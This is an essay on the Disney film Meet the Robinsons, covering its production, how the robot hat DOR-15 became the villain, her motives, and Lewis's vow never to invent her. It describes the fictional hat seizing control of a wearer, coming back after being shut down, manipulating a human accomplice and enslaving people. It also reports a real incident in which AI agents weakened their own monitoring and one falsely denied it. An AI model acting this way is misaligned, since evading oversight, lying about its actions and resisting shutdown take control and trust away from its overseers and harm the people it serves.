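# Meet the Robinsons (2007) and DOR-15, the robot hat that turns on its inventor

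## The film, the book behind it and how the hat became the villain

*Meet the Robinsons* is a computer-animated science fiction comedy that Walt Disney Animation Studios released in March 2007. It was Stephen Anderson's first feature as director, and its script loosely adapts *A Day with Wilbur Robinson*, a picture book by the American author and illustrator William Joyce. The hero is a twelve-year-old orphan who travels to the future. For most of the film the villain seems to be a lanky man with a moustache and a bowler hat, but the real villain is the hat, a robot called DOR-15, or Doris, that the orphan will grow up to invent. Doris is a rogue creation, meaning a made thing that chooses to act against its maker's purposes, rather than one that breaks or is misused. The film refers to Doris as "she". Anderson told LondonNet in 2007 that he found this funny, along with the whole idea of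 a hat with an evil mind.

### The plot

Lewis lives in an orphanage, where his inventions misfire, scare off the couples who come to meet him and exhaust his roommate, Mike "Goob" Yagoobian. Hoping to find the mother who gave him up as a baby, he builds the Memory Scanner, a machine that displays a person's memories, and takes it to his school's science fair. There a boy named Wilbur Robinson, who says he comes from the future, warns him about a man in a bowler hat who has stolen a time machine. The hat, Doris, sabotages the scanner, and the fair ends in chaos. Bowler Hat Guy steals the scanner and tries to sell it to a company, InventCo, but can't work it.

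Wilbur uses a second time machine to take Lewis to the future, which Disney Animation's *Meet the Robinsons* synopsis places in 2037, but they crash. Lewis agrees to repair the machine if Wilbur will then take him to see his mother. Meanwhile, he gets to know Wilbur's eccentric family, though Wilbur's father, the inventor Cornelius, is away. When Wilbur admits that he lied about the promise, Lewis runs off and accepts the same offer from Bowler Hat Guy.

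It is a trap. Bowler Hat Guy turns out to be a grown-up Goob, still bitter about a baseball catch he missed because Lewis had kept him awake, and Lewis turns out to be the young Cornelius, Wilbur's father. Doris is one of Cornelius's rejected inventions. Back in the past, Goob sells InventCo the scanner and then the Helping Hat, for which Doris was the prototype. The mass-produced hats enslave their wearers, and Wilbur vanishes. Lewis repairs the time machine, goes back and erases Doris by vowing never to invent her.

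After the future is restored, Wilbur takes Lewis to the night his mother left him, and Lewis decides not to meet her. Back in the present, he wakes Goob in time for the catch and demonstrates the scanner at the fair. An InventCo scientist who is judging the fair adopts him with her husband, Bud Robinson.

### A picture book about false teeth

Very little of this comes from Joyce's 1990 book, in which a boy visits his best friend Wilbur and helps look for Wilbur's grandfather's false teeth. Publishers Weekly's *Day W/Wilbur Robinson*, a review of the first edition, found hardly any formal plot beyond that search. The reviewer enjoyed the paintings and the household, which includes an aunt with a life-sized train set and a grandfather who trains a band of dancing frogs. Joyce based the Robinsons on a childhood friend's family in Shreveport, Louisiana. The mother drove a purple Lincoln up a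 purple driveway, past poodles dyed purple, and nobody ever remarked on it. He tells the story in /Film's *Meet The Robinsons At 15*, an oral history from December 2022, which also notes that the book has no orphanage and no bowler hat, so Doris has no counterpart in it.

It is harder to say whether the book has time travel. Joyce, in the same oral history, remembers that dinosaurs show up in it "and time travel is used". Mari Ness, in Reactor's *When Even Dinosaur Fights Aren't Enough* (2016), credits the idea to Disney's animators, who needed something more exciting than a search for missing teeth. The publisher's blurb, reproduced in TeachingBooks' *Book Description for A Day with Wilbur Robinson*, mentions somebody leaving "the Time Machine on". However, PaperBackSwap's *A Day with Wilbur Robinson* attaches that blurb to a forty-page hardcover from September 2006, and a Booklist review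 in Iowa City Public Library's *A day with Wilbur Robinson* record describes Joyce expanding his 1990 title. By 2006 the film had been a time-travel story for about four years, so the book's time machine may well have come from the film.

The library's summary mentions only the teeth and the relatives, as does the abstract for a 1990 edition in the Children's Picture Book Database entry on *A day with Wilbur Robinson*. One of the original pictures may still include a time machine, and Joyce ought to know. But no description of the book, including his own, mentions a time-travel plot. He says the same of the live-action scripts he later wrote, which included things from the age of the dinosaurs but were really about two friends finding their places in their families.

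### An adopted director

Those scripts took up most of the 1990s. The producer Bill Borden saw proofs of the book while shooting another film in Joyce's home town, and he and Joyce pitched it to Disney by telephone as a live-action feature. The executive on the call didn't laugh or ask any questions, but she optioned the book the next day. Joyce told /Film that he then wrote eleven or twelve drafts. Meanwhile, the studio considered directors including Steven Spielberg, Peter Jackson and Diane Keaton, and worried about the cost of singing frogs and spaceships. Eventually an executive named Leo Chu helped Joyce move the project to the animation department.

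There the screenwriter Jon Bernstein wrote the draft that became the film. In Animation Magazine's *Meet the Robinsons Director Stephen Anderson*, Anderson credited Bernstein with the time travel, the orphan story and the Memory Scanner, and said Joyce's whole book amounted to one sequence of the film, in which Lewis meets the family. Borden disliked the new direction and told the studio that orphanages and meeting yourself in the future did not seem to belong in Joyce's world.

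Anderson had asked Disney for a chance to direct, and he received the script in December 2002, as he was finishing work as story supervisor on *Brother Bear*. Nobody at the studio knew that his parents had adopted him as a baby. He said in the interview *So Here's To You, Mr. Robinson!* that he had never lived in an orphanage and never lacked a family, so the accounts of the film that call him an orphan, including LondonNet's introduction, are misleading. But he shared Lewis's questions about where he came from, who his birth mother was and why she gave him up.

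Anderson's own adoption shaped the film. As he remembers it, adoption framed the story at the beginning and end of the first draft he read, and he moved it to the centre. He also gave Lewis his own answer about searching for birth parents. As a boy he had planned to look up his birth records when he turned eighteen, but in his mid-twenties he noticed that he had forgotten to, because his family and the career he was building mattered more to him. The film's motto about moving forward and the scene in which Lewis sees his mother and lets her go both grew out of this experience and Bernstein's story of an adopted friend who did find his birth parents. Anderson told Animated Views that he had imagined such a meeting all his life. At the Los Angeles premiere he sat next to his adoptive mother during that scene and heard her crying.

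The villain, Goob, is the other boy in the orphanage, and he does not let go of what happened to him. Anderson conceived the adult Goob as a child whose growth stopped when Lewis wronged him.

### From henchman to mastermind

Disney usually storyboarded a film one act at a time, often starting production before the later acts existed. As an experiment, it had a small team storyboard the whole of Anderson's film, which took six to eight months, before deciding whether to make it. According to /Film, the bowler hat became a sentient henchman during this period. In DisneyGeek's *Meet the Robinsons*, a copy of Disney's production notes, Anderson explains that the team wanted a reason for Bowler Hat Guy always to wear a bowler hat, and came up with a "hench hat" that was also an invention gone wrong.

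Her wearer, Bowler Hat Guy, was changing as well. He began as a composed, stealthy villain with a British accent, somewhat like the comic actor Terry-Thomas. As the team made him more childish, he came to look like a boy's idea of a villain, with a moustache and a cape. Anderson had recorded a temporary voice for him and kept the part after everybody got used to it.

The storyboard screening went very well, with a few people standing to applaud, and full production started in 2004. In January 2006 Disney announced that it was buying Pixar, and John Lasseter, who had directed *Toy Story*, took creative charge of Disney's animation too. *He Runs That Mickey Mouse Outfit* (Holson, 2007), a New York Times profile, opens with Lasseter watching an early cut of the film that March. According to a reprint of the article, *John Lasseter* (2007), he thought the villain was neither threatening nor scary,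 and he and his colleagues spent six hours telling Anderson what they thought. Anderson remembers the meeting lasting a couple of hours and recalls biting his lip.

Anderson gave his fullest account of the objection to LondonNet. Bowler Hat Guy was a buffoon who was supposed to turn frightening now and then, but he was so silly in the silly scenes that nobody could take him seriously in the others. Pixar's people suggested making him a serious villain. Anderson and his team did not want to, partly because they had been avoiding a standard menacing villain. Instead, they looked at the relationship between the man and his hat, which they had already begun to develop, and wondered whether the hat might be running the whole scheme.

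That solved the problem of menace and kept the comedy. Bowler Hat Guy could stay a fool because someone cleverer was now duping him. Audiences would take Doris for his sidekick and learn late in the film that he was hers. The producer, Dorothy McKim, told Desowitz in *Meet The Robinsons* that the pair became "more of a mother and son where she's really the evil one". The finished film also raised the stakes by adding a dinosaur and a future ruled by hats, neither of which was in the first version.

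In the oral history, Anderson dwells on what the change did for Goob. With the hat as the manipulator, Goob became a misguided man, hurt long ago and led further astray by her, and the film could redeem him. Anderson liked this because Disney villains seldom got such treatment at the time. He describes it as something the team discovered along the way and were pleased with, rather than as their original aim. He doesn't discuss how the change also moved Goob's malice into a machine Lewis himself invented, which the film doesn't redeem.

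It is not clear exactly when in 2006 the team settled on this. Jim Hill Media's *WDFA hopes that movie-goers will be bowled over*, written that August while the work was under way, describes a milder fix, in which a few new lines and some altered scenes gave Bowler Hat Guy more edge. Its account of the changes leaves out Doris. Perhaps the team had not yet made her the villain, or the people who talked to Hill were keeping the twist secret.

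The hat, Doris, was already in the film before Lasseter gave his notes. The changes that followed made her the primary villain, with an agenda her partner knows nothing about. In the year of release, Anderson said, "She was in the movie before but we elevated her status." He described her as being on an equal footing with Bowler Hat Guy in the earlier version. The oral history, fifteen years later, also places her among the ideas of the first storyboards. Ness's later account in Reactor mistakenly says that "the villain's only minion was a talking frog" until the rewrite introduced the evil hat. The mistake is understandable, because Holson's article mentions that "a diabolical sidekick had been added" between the two screenings Lasseter attended, and a reader who knows the finished film will naturally take that to mean Doris.

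### How much of the film changed

Accounts of the rework usually put it at 60% of the film. The Holson article reports that nearly 60% of the original film was cut within ten months, and a day later Cartoon Brew's *Lasseter in the NY Times* cited the figure as a sign of how badly the old management had run the studio. Anderson himself told Animation Magazine that "we ended up re-doing about 60% of the film", at a point when the animation was about 85% finished.

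Michael Belzer, who supervised the animation, gave a figure that sounds much lower than Anderson's. He told Desowitz that his crew "peeled back to 30% of the animation, which was a lot to redo". This is usually read to mean that they redid 30%. He could also have meant that the animation went from 85% finished back to 30%, a loss of 55 points, which would be close to Anderson's figure. Even if the crew redid only 30%, the two men may not disagree, since Anderson was talking about the film and Belzer about the animation, and a sequence can get a new purpose in the story while keeping many of its shots.

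Joyce says in the oral history that he has often read that Lasseter came in and "they threw out 50% of the movie", "and that's just not ...". His account carries some weight because he was an executive producer and saw the screenings, though he was a consultant on the story and did not run the production. But he is denying that half the film was thrown out, and a sequence can be redone without being discarded. A good deal lasted from the first storyboards to the release, including a running joke in which Wilbur claims that his father looks like the actor Tom Selleck. Anderson's 60% is the best figure available for how much the crew reworked, but it is a poor guide to how much of the original story disappeared.

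Mark Anthony Austin, one of the animators, still believes Disney should have made the first storyboarded version unaltered. Anderson's view has shifted. In 2007, while promoting the DVD, he said that all of the ideas had made the film better. In 2022 he told /Film that he had been too tired to argue, and that some of the changes he accepted made the film different without improving it. His example was an earlier opening that he had preferred, and he did not complain about the new villain.

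## What DOR-15 is and how she turns on her maker

What makes Doris a rogue creation is that she chooses to act against her maker. Plenty of Lewis's inventions go wrong without choosing anything.

### Broken, misused or rogue

Lewis shows the Harringtons, a couple who might adopt him, a machine meant to dispense neat portions of peanut butter and jelly. It jams and then bursts all over them, and Mr Harrington turns out to be allergic. Thirty years later the Robinsons use a version at dinner that still doesn't work properly. Lewis mends it, and it explodes again. The machine fails badly at its purpose, but it has no aims of its own, and a better design would fix it.

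The Memory Scanner has a different problem. Once Lewis has shown Bowler Hat Guy how to switch it on, it works for a thief exactly as it would have for its inventor. All the harm comes from who takes it to InventCo and why.

At the science fair, Doris climbs inside the scanner before the demonstration and removes some of the screws. A blade flies off, hits a light and starts a chain of accidents that ends with the sprinklers going off. Lewis has failed many times before, so he takes this for another of his own failures and gives up inventing.

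Doris acts deliberately. She escapes, recruits an accomplice, tells him a story that suits her and carries out a plan across two time periods. She also ducks out of sight when somebody might notice her at a window. A malfunction wouldn't explain this behavior, although Cornelius stores her among his failed inventions. Raspberry Pi's *Real-life DOR-15 bowler hat from Disney’s Meet the Robinsons*, a post about a hobby project that copies her, calls her "a best-of-intentions experiment gone horribly wrong". That description would be reasonable if her story had stopped at the laboratory, since a badly designed hat might clamp itself onto a man and interfere with his brain without wanting anything.

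### The test, the shutdown and the escape

Cornelius built her to do small jobs for whoever wore her. All The Tropes, a fan site, gives brushing teeth and adjusting a tie as examples. In a flashback that Goob narrates, Doris then pulls herself down over the eyes of a laboratory assistant who looks like the comedian Stan Laurel and takes control of him. All The Tropes adds that she uses him to attack Cornelius.

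DOR-15 needed someone to build her and someone to wear her, but she seized control on her own. She could not stop Cornelius from shutting her down, however, and she spent some time in a storeroom.

Then she broke out, though it is not clear how. In BreezeWiki's *DOR-15*, a fan wiki's entry on the character, she simply reactivates, and Goob says Cornelius shut her down "or so you thought". Nobody seems to have let her out. So before she meets Goob, she can already override a human mind, come back from a shutdown and get through a locked door.

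### What she needs a person for

It is a little odd, then, that she works with Goob at all. When she finds him, he is throwing eggs at the Robinson Industries building, his entire plan for revenge. She drags him away with a metal claw, and from then on she does nearly everything that takes skill. When they search the orphanage roof for Lewis, Goob is proud to find a stick, while she detects traces of time travel and Wilbur's DNA.

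Doris can't become a product on her own. One hat can take over only one wearer, as she did in the laboratory, and she was shut down for it. To control everybody, she needs millions of copies. That requires a company with factories, and a company will want to deal with a presentable inventor. She also needs customers. The hats can attach themselves by force, as later scenes show, but people who have bought a Helping Hat will put it on willingly, before anyone has reason to fear it.

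This probably explains the time travel too. In 2037 Cornelius knows what she is and runs the leading company in her line of business. Thirty years earlier nobody has heard of her, and her future inventor is a discouraged boy. The pair need a time machine to get there, and by luck Wilbur has left the Robinsons' garage door ajar, so Goob is able to take one.

TV Tropes, a fan-edited catalogue of storytelling devices, quotes Goob's account of how he and Doris chose a plan. He tells Lewis that his own plan was brilliant, but "we went with Doris's", to which he made "a very, very important contribution". According to BreezeWiki, his contribution was the idea of stealing the Memory Scanner and selling it first to get a foot in the door. If that's right, the theft that drives most of the film was Goob's addition to a plan that was always about selling hats.

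At the science fair Doris does the sabotage alone, and after the chaos she puts the screws back so that Goob can carry off a complete machine. InventCo is another matter. Goob has to do the talking, so she hovers outside the boardroom and feeds him his lines on a screen. When she hides to avoid being seen, he covers for her by complaining that the sun is in his eyes, and the chief executive lowers the blinds. Without her, Goob explains that he hopes to crush the dreams of a poor little orphan boy. He then presses the wrong button, ties himself and the chief executive together with the headphone cords, and ends up on the street. (Ethan Sandler voices both the chief executive and the hat.)

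The failure also shows that Doris doesn't know how to work the scanner, even though she has been inside it and taken it apart. She and Goob kidnap Lewis so that he can show them how, and once he has, she ties him up. When Wilbur and Carl rescue Lewis and take the scanner, she gets it back by driving a claw through Carl's chest. Goob returns to InventCo, now able to demonstrate the scanner, and this time the company wants a contract.

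The hat goes into production after the scanner, and TV Tropes describes her copies spreading to nearly every home before she turns them on their owners. By then she no longer needs Goob, the only person who ever helped her by choice. "I just wanted to ruin his future, not this!" he protests, and a swarm of hats pulls him down. One TV Tropes entry says that she kills him, but another points out that the shot ends before it is clear whether the hats are about to cut him up or control him.

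### Why she doesn't simply take over Goob

Goob wears DOR-15 on his head for much of the film, and although she can control the people who wear her, he keeps his own mind throughout. At one point he takes the time machine to fetch a dinosaur without asking her, and she is furious when she finds out.

One possible reason is that a controlled person makes a bad salesman. The frog that the pair later capture speaks in a monotone and repeats whatever it hears, which would not persuade a company's board, although Goob is hardly better. A likelier reason is that the story needs Goob to be responsible for some of what he does, because the film later redeems him and he would have nothing to apologise for if he had been controlled.

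So Doris has to manipulate him in the ordinary way. Spirochaete Trail's *Bundles of Joyce* (2025), an essay on the film, argues that she latches onto Goob because he thinks so little of himself, and absorbs his identity until other people know him only as the Bowler Hat Guy. This seems right. She offers a lonely man a friend, a common enemy and a plan, and he carries it out. D23's *Meet the Robinsons (film)*, an entry in Disney's own encyclopedia, describes her by the role she pretends to play, as his "diabolical hat and constant companion".

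### What she wants

Almost everything the film reveals about her motive comes from Goob. He tells Lewis that Cornelius invented her to be "a slave to humankind", that she knew she was capable of much more, and that she wanted revenge, as Goob did, after Cornelius could not see her potential and shut her down.

Goob is an unreliable narrator of DOR-15's story. He introduces it as "a tale of deception and woe", apparently without registering the word "deception". He says that Cornelius shut her down because he failed to appreciate her, but the film shows the shutdown coming just after she has taken over a man's head. Goob is also wrong about his own childhood. He says that the other children all hated him, while the film shows one of them admiring his binder and another inviting him to spend time together.

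Doris may still feel something like a grievance. TV Tropes notes that the film twice uses a shot of her eye to lead into her backstory, a common way to show that a character is remembering. Her complaint isn't absurd either, because if she has a mind, Cornelius built a thinking being to straighten ties and switched it off when it turned out to want something else.

But the grievance explains too little of what she does. Revenge for the shutdown can't explain the seizure in the laboratory, because the seizure came first. Resentment of slavery might, but it explains less of what she does after meeting Goob, because by then she is free. She can fly, and nobody is looking for her. If she wanted only to hurt Cornelius, ruining his career with the stolen scanner would be enough. But she also enslaves a world of people who never harmed her and covers it with buildings in her own shape.

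Fans who have written about her mostly see power as her motive. BreezeWiki describes her as "wishing to be the master rather than a helper" and has her seeking revenge only after the shutdown. Tropedia's *Meet the Robinsons*, another fan catalogue, says that Goob has an excuse for his behaviour but that Doris "is just evil". That goes too far, since the film does give her a reason, though only second-hand. The best reading is that she has both motives and that the desire to rule is stronger. It is also quite possible that she shaped her grievance to appeal to Goob. He blames Cornelius for his wasted life, and she tells him a story about a gifted creature whom Cornelius wasted.

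Spirochaete Trail reads her less literally, as a symbol of Lewis's self-doubt, which he creates himself and which comes back to wreck what he might achieve. It also associates hats throughout the film with hiding one's identity. Wilbur, for instance, keeps putting hats on Lewis so that the family won't recognise his hair. This reading explains well why the villain is a hat and why she attacks the head. It doesn't do much to explain why she wants factories, and the essay itself acknowledges that she has a will of her own and ambitions beyond vengeance.

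Her design is harder to explain than her motive. A hat needs arms to adjust ties, but it doesn't need to control minds, and the film gives no hint of why Cornelius would have built that in or whether he knew he had. Perhaps she was supposed to read her wearer's intentions in order to help, and the connection turned out to run both ways, but that is a guess. It is also unclear whether the mass-produced hats are separate minds that all make the same choice or parts of a single Doris. TV Tropes leaves both possibilities open. If the hats are separate minds, InventCo has manufactured millions of rogue creations rather than one.

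Her motive is easier to state than anything investigators have so far found in real AI systems that work against their makers' wishes. Goob explains Doris's grudge to Lewis in a few sentences. In October 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, described two incidents in which AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had weakened the systems monitoring them. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), the agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards and treated routine instructions as permission to weaken them. One then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI suggested that this might be "benign" over-persistence, but said it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation". Nothing in its account points to a grudge, and the agents may not meet the definition of a rogue creation. If they merely misread their instructions, they are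 closer to the sandwich machine than to the hat, though the false denial makes that harder to accept.

### The smaller hat and the loyal robot

Doris builds a miniature hat that lets Goob control animals while he stays in the time machine. It flies to a target, clamps on and relays Goob's orders. It is the only invention in the film made by another invention. The hat looks sinister but never rebels, and by the definition it is a tool.

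Goob first uses the hat on Frankie, one of the singing frogs that belong to Wilbur's mother, and orders him to seize Lewis. Frankie replies that the room is full of people and that he has little arms. He says he isn't sure "how well this plan was thought through", then calls Goob "Master". Goob decides he needs somebody bigger who won't talk back, and fetches a Tyrannosaurus from the past. The dinosaur chases Lewis into a corner, can't reach him, and raises the same objection in subtitles. InventCo's chief executive, who was not under a hat's control, had already said much the same.

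This running joke probably wasn't meant as a theory of mind control, but it separates judgement from the freedom to act on it. The frog and the dinosaur can see that the plan is bad, and they say so, but they aren't rebelling, because the hat still controls what they do. When Wilbur knocks it off the dinosaur's head, the animal is friendly and the family keeps him as a pet. The frogs take a shovel and drive away with the little hat in the boot of a car.

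Carl, the Robinsons' robot, has plenty of freedom and, unlike DOR-15, stays loyal. The same inventor built him, and Lewis is already working on him near the end of the film. Carl argues with Wilbur about hiding the theft of the time machine from the family. He calculates a 99.9999999% chance that Wilbur will never exist if the plan fails. He makes up a password for the garage without telling anyone what it is, and he lists the loss of his bicycle among the consequences of the open garage door. TV Tropes' *Characters* calls him the least strange member of the household.

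Carl also has a mind of his own and serves people, so neither trait explains why Doris went rogue and he did not. He works for the Robinsons and brings them their dinner, but they treat him as one of the family, and he has friends and possessions, while Doris was a prototype for an accessory. The film doesn't show enough of Doris's life before the test to establish that kindness made Carl good and neglect made her bad. She may have been dangerous from the moment Cornelius switched her on.

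Carl and Doris also take opposite views of being invented. When Lewis leaves for his own time, Carl makes him promise not to forget to build him, and would like more muscles. Doris has tried to replace the world that produced her. According to BreezeWiki, she even tries to drop a chandelier on Lewis, though he will one day invent her and she still needs him to work the scanner. This is her least calculated act, and perhaps the best evidence that some of her hatred is genuine.

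### The hat-ruled future

Before Doris takes control of any of the film's time periods, each has its own look, created by art director Robh Ruppel. He told Desowitz that he removed most of the blue and the stronger colours from scenes set in the past because Lewis moves further from his answer whenever he looks back. The present is warm but boxy, repetitive and a little cluttered. Ruppel saved blue skies and bright magentas for the future, where the buildings curve and nothing blocks the view. Anderson wanted the future's surfaces to suggest an iPod, with a lot of glass and soft stucco, under puffy clouds.

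For Doris's version, Ruppel drew on his childhood memories of Pasadena, Texas, which he described as a grimy, smoky oil refinery town. He exaggerated it until there was "no human touch" left. "It's just one big giant factory," he said. A factory world suits Doris better than a ruined city would have, because she has spent the film trying to get into production. It doesn't seem to make anything for people, who are there to wear the hats.

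Lewis watches the change happen around him. A green vortex opens in the sky above the Robinsons' house, the landscape loses its colour, and towers shaped like bowler hats replace the curved buildings. A huge mobile base shaped like Doris, which BreezeWiki calls Mega-Doris, stands in place of the observatory where the family lived. The Robinsons are still there, but they now wear Helping Hats, and the women wear black lipstick. When Lewis tries to talk to them, they don't know who he is, and unlike the frog and the dinosaur, they don't object to anything.

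## Failure, blame and the decision never to invent the hat

Before the hats take them over, the Robinsons give Lewis probably the happiest evening of his life by cheering a machine that blows up.

### The dinner

Carl is serving sandwiches from the peanut butter and jelly machine when it jams, and Wilbur volunteers Lewis to fix it. Lewis isn't sure he can, but the family begs him to try, and a few minutes later the machine has covered everybody in peanut butter and jelly. TV Tropes' *Heartwarming / Meet the Robinsons* points out how terrified he looks as he stammers his apologies. He has reason to be, since he has counted 124 adoption interviews, and the last couple to interview him walked out after the same machine sprayed them.

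The Robinsons congratulate him instead. Billie, the aunt with the life-sized toy train, tells him, "From failure, you learn. From success, not so much." Wilbur's mother, Franny, proposes a toast to his brilliant failure, and they all throw their drinks in their own faces. Aunt Petunia, a hand puppet, is the only relative who isn't pleased.

By this point Wilbur has shown Lewis a row of Cornelius's time machine prototypes, so Lewis knows that the great inventor failed many times too. Later Cornelius says he is proudest of the Memory Scanner, the invention Lewis has just given up on.

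Anderson tried to run the production in much the same spirit. In *So Here's To You, Mr. Robinson!* he said his job was to "eliminate fear from the process" for about 300 people over four and a half years, because frightened people can't create freely. He also admitted that he tends to beat himself up over his mistakes and said the film had helped him with that.

The machine's failure at dinner only dirties the Robinsons' clothes. When it burst over the Harringtons, Mrs Harrington had to inject her allergic husband with an adrenaline pen. Nobody at the Robinsons' table mentions the earlier accident, though the invention was the same, the fault was much the same, and only the people standing in front of it were different.

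### Where the motto came from

After a failure, the family tells Lewis to "keep moving forward", which Wilbur has already taught him as Cornelius's motto. The film closes with a Walt Disney quotation containing the same words, so the filmmakers may have taken the motto from him. Adam Dykstra, one of the animators, told /Film that the line "came from Disney himself", and D23's anniversary post *Celebrate 10 Years of Meet the Robinsons with These Walt Disney Quotes* centres on the connection.

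Anderson remembers it the other way round. He and Bernstein came up with the phrase while discussing adoption early in their work on the story. Several years later, he found the words in a book of Disney's sayings, and people told him to put them at the end of the film. It is less clear who made the final decision. In its DVD review, Animated Views (2007) credited Lasseter with the idea of showing the quotation on screen, but acknowledged that Anderson gives a different account in his commentary. Anderson's account is safer to believe because he was there and the reviewer gives no source for the Lasseter version.

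The order matters because the phrase picked up new meanings. For Anderson and Bernstein, it was about letting go of the past. The Robinson family then let them "develop it a little farther," as Anderson put it, and treat failure as a beginning. Disney's sentence is about being curious and doing new things, not about failure.

These ideas are usually compatible, but they conflict when an inventor has to decide what to do with a failed invention. To learn from it, he has to study it, possibly for a long time. If he is letting go of the past, or is already curious about the next project, he will put it in a storeroom.

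### Who was to blame

Cornelius put Doris in a storeroom and moved on. This fits the contrast Anderson draws, in the production notes on DisneyGeek, between living for the future and "getting stuck on the things that didn't work in the past". Fandom's *Lewis Robinson* criticises Cornelius for turning a blind eye to his failed inventions, and adds that he was away on business and didn't know Doris had escaped.

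The inventor is hard to blame just for testing the hat on a person, since someone eventually has to wear it to see whether it works. He should have tried it on something else first, though, and the film doesn't show whether he did. He then shut the hat down quickly, which was the best thing he did.

The storage is much harder to defend. By then he had seen what she could do to a wearer, yet he kept her in one piece, in a place she could break out of, apparently with no alarm to warn anyone if she did. He may have kept her because he values his failures and wanted to study her, or because she might have a mind, which would make destroying her a serious act. But both are reasons to watch her more closely. He doesn't seem to have warned his family either, because Wilbur tells Lewis to look out for a tall man in a bowler hat and says nothing about the hat itself. BreezeWiki suggests that Cornelius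 would have deactivated her properly if he had learned of the escape sooner. That's probably true, but he was responsible for making sure he would find out.

Wilbur's mistake is more ordinary. Franny tells him to shut the garage door tight or the alarm won't engage. He says yes but leaves it ajar. Goob gives the credit to "that pointy-haired little kid who forgot to lock the garage door". But Wilbur is thirteen, and whoever set up the alarm shares the blame, because it protected the only two time machines in existence and stays off when the door is open.

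Wilbur's next decisions are worse. He persuades Carl not to tell the family, apparently because he dreads the punishment, and he lies to Lewis to get the other time machine repaired. As soon as Franny finds out, she wants to call Cornelius, the one member of the family who certainly knew what the hat could do. Wilbur could have had Cornelius's help hours earlier. He eventually does what he had falsely promised and takes Lewis to see his mother, even though a change to that night might wipe Wilbur out again.

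During Goob's first pitch at InventCo, the chief executive asks, "You mean you haven't thought this through?" The line is a joke about Goob, but somebody should have asked the same question when the company took on the hat, and as far as the film shows, nobody did. InventCo could not have known about the accident in Cornelius's laboratory, which lay decades in the future. It could have tried the hat on someone, since a single trial had exposed Doris before. But by then she had learned to wait, so another trial would quite possibly have shown a polite and useful hat. The company's real failure was to manufacture a machine without understanding how it worked. It should have turned down the hat because Goob couldn't have explained it.

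Lewis kept Goob awake by working on the scanner. He had fair warning that this was a problem, because Mildred, the director of the orphanage, told him that he owed Goob for it. Goob was so worried about falling asleep at the game that he took her coffee. Lewis could therefore have foreseen a tired roommate and perhaps a bad game, but not the beating from the other players or the decades of brooding. Goob brought some of the brooding on himself. After the game the coach advises the boy to let it go, but then his own adult self turns up and tells him to let it "fester and boil inside of you".

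### Making it up to Goob

When Lewis finds out who Bowler Hat Guy is, he says he is sorry that the man's life turned out so badly, but adds, "don't blame me, you messed it up yourself". The remark is a poor apology but a fairly accurate account of what happened.

Lewis does better once the good future is back, and asks Wilbur to let Goob join the family. Wilbur objects that Goob stole the time machine, tried to ruin Lewis's future and smells as if he hasn't showered in thirty years. Lewis drags his future son by the ear until he gives in, but Goob has already slipped away, leaving his list of evil plans with a question mark at the bottom. Back in his own time, Lewis runs to the baseball field before dealing with the chaos at the science fair. Goob has lost sleep because of him, so Lewis shouts at him to wake up, and Goob makes the catch.

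Some TV Tropes contributors find this unsatisfying. They object that Goob is barely awake when he catches the ball and has no idea what he has been spared. The bitter adult, who might have learned to let go, never comes to exist. And Lewis rewrites history for Goob just after deciding not to do so for himself. They concede that Lewis was trying to help Goob, not teach him a lesson. That seems to me to answer the first two complaints, because if you have harmed someone, you owe it to him to repair the harm whether or not doing so improves his character.

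The third complaint has more force, but I think it fails too. Lewis leaves his mother alone because he now has a family and doesn't need a different past. He is giving up his own claim, but he has no right to give up Goob's.

An earlier version of the ending dealt with the problem differently. As Fandom describes it, Lewis takes the adult Goob to the game, where Goob yells at his sleeping younger self. He realizes that he never had to ruin anyone's future, only wake himself up, then thanks Lewis and fades away. According to Fandom, the reason for replacing this ending is unknown. However, Animated Views lists an alternate version of Goob's win among the DVD's deleted scenes, and Anderson introduces each scene by explaining what he changed and why, so the reason is probably on the disc.

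### The vow

Lewis makes Doris no such offer. He escapes the hat-ruled future in the repaired time machine, chased by an enormous Doris and then a swarm of hats. According to Fandom, he is berating himself for inventing her when he realizes that he hasn't invented her yet. He flies back to InventCo and tells Goob, who is about to sign the contract, that Doris is using him. When she attacks, Lewis tells her, "I am never going to invent you," and she dissolves.

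His reasoning is roughly this:

1. Doris exists only if Lewis invents her.
2. If she exists, disaster follows.
3. Lewis can settle now that he will never invent her.
4. So, if he does settle it, she never exists.

DOR-15 exists only if Lewis invents her, so his decision never to do so is enough to get rid of her. The disaster is his reason for making that decision.

DOR-15 cannot exist unless Lewis invents her. BreezeWiki's editors point out that she would have erased herself by killing him as a boy, so once Lewis understood this, her attack could not have saved her. But someone else might invent a hat that helps its wearer, especially in a future where buildings already put themselves up in seconds. If Lewis stays out of it, a less careful inventor may build one, and Lewis is the only inventor who knows what can go wrong. He could warn people, though it isn't obvious who would believe him.

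The claim that Doris's existence leads to disaster is too strong. She existed for a while in the good future without ruling anything. To take over, she needed an escape, an embittered accomplice, an open garage and a careless manufacturer, and a better lock might have stopped her. TV Tropes contributors defend the vow never to invent her by arguing that she is too dangerous to stop once invented. They have a point, since she had already come back from one shutdown, but that only shows that inventing her is a terrible risk, not that disaster is certain.

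Lewis might also keep the benefit by changing the design, since a hat with no access to the wearer's brain could still straighten ties. You could say that such a hat wouldn't be Doris, so he could make it without breaking his vow. But he never finds out which part of the design made her what she was, and until he does, it seems wise not to build any hat of this kind.

The decision also deprives people of little, since they can brush their own teeth without Helping Hats. It would be much harder if Doris had been a medicine, or even the Memory Scanner. The scanner also contributed to the disaster, yet nobody suggests that Lewis should never have built it.

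The remaining question is whether Lewis has the power to settle the matter, and he gets far more help with this than a real inventor would. He is twelve and is making a promise on behalf of a man of forty-two, who might break it. He might also build Doris without realising it, since Cornelius presumably set out to make a helpful hat. But Doris vanishes on the spot, so Lewis learns immediately that he will keep his word. Real inventors get no such confirmation. They also can't visit the future they are deciding about, whereas Lewis has met his own enslaved family and watched a recording of the hats' conquest on the Memory Scanner. Real inventors have to guess, often badly. If they refused to build anything that might conceivably hurt somebody, they would have to refuse the sandwich machine too, because it could hurt people like Mr Harrington.

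### The time-travel objection

Lewis's vow never to invent Doris creates a paradox, because it removes his reason for making it. If Doris never exists, she never meets Goob, who presumably goes on throwing eggs. Then nobody steals a time machine, Wilbur has no reason to visit the science fair, and Lewis never sees the future that made him give up the hat.

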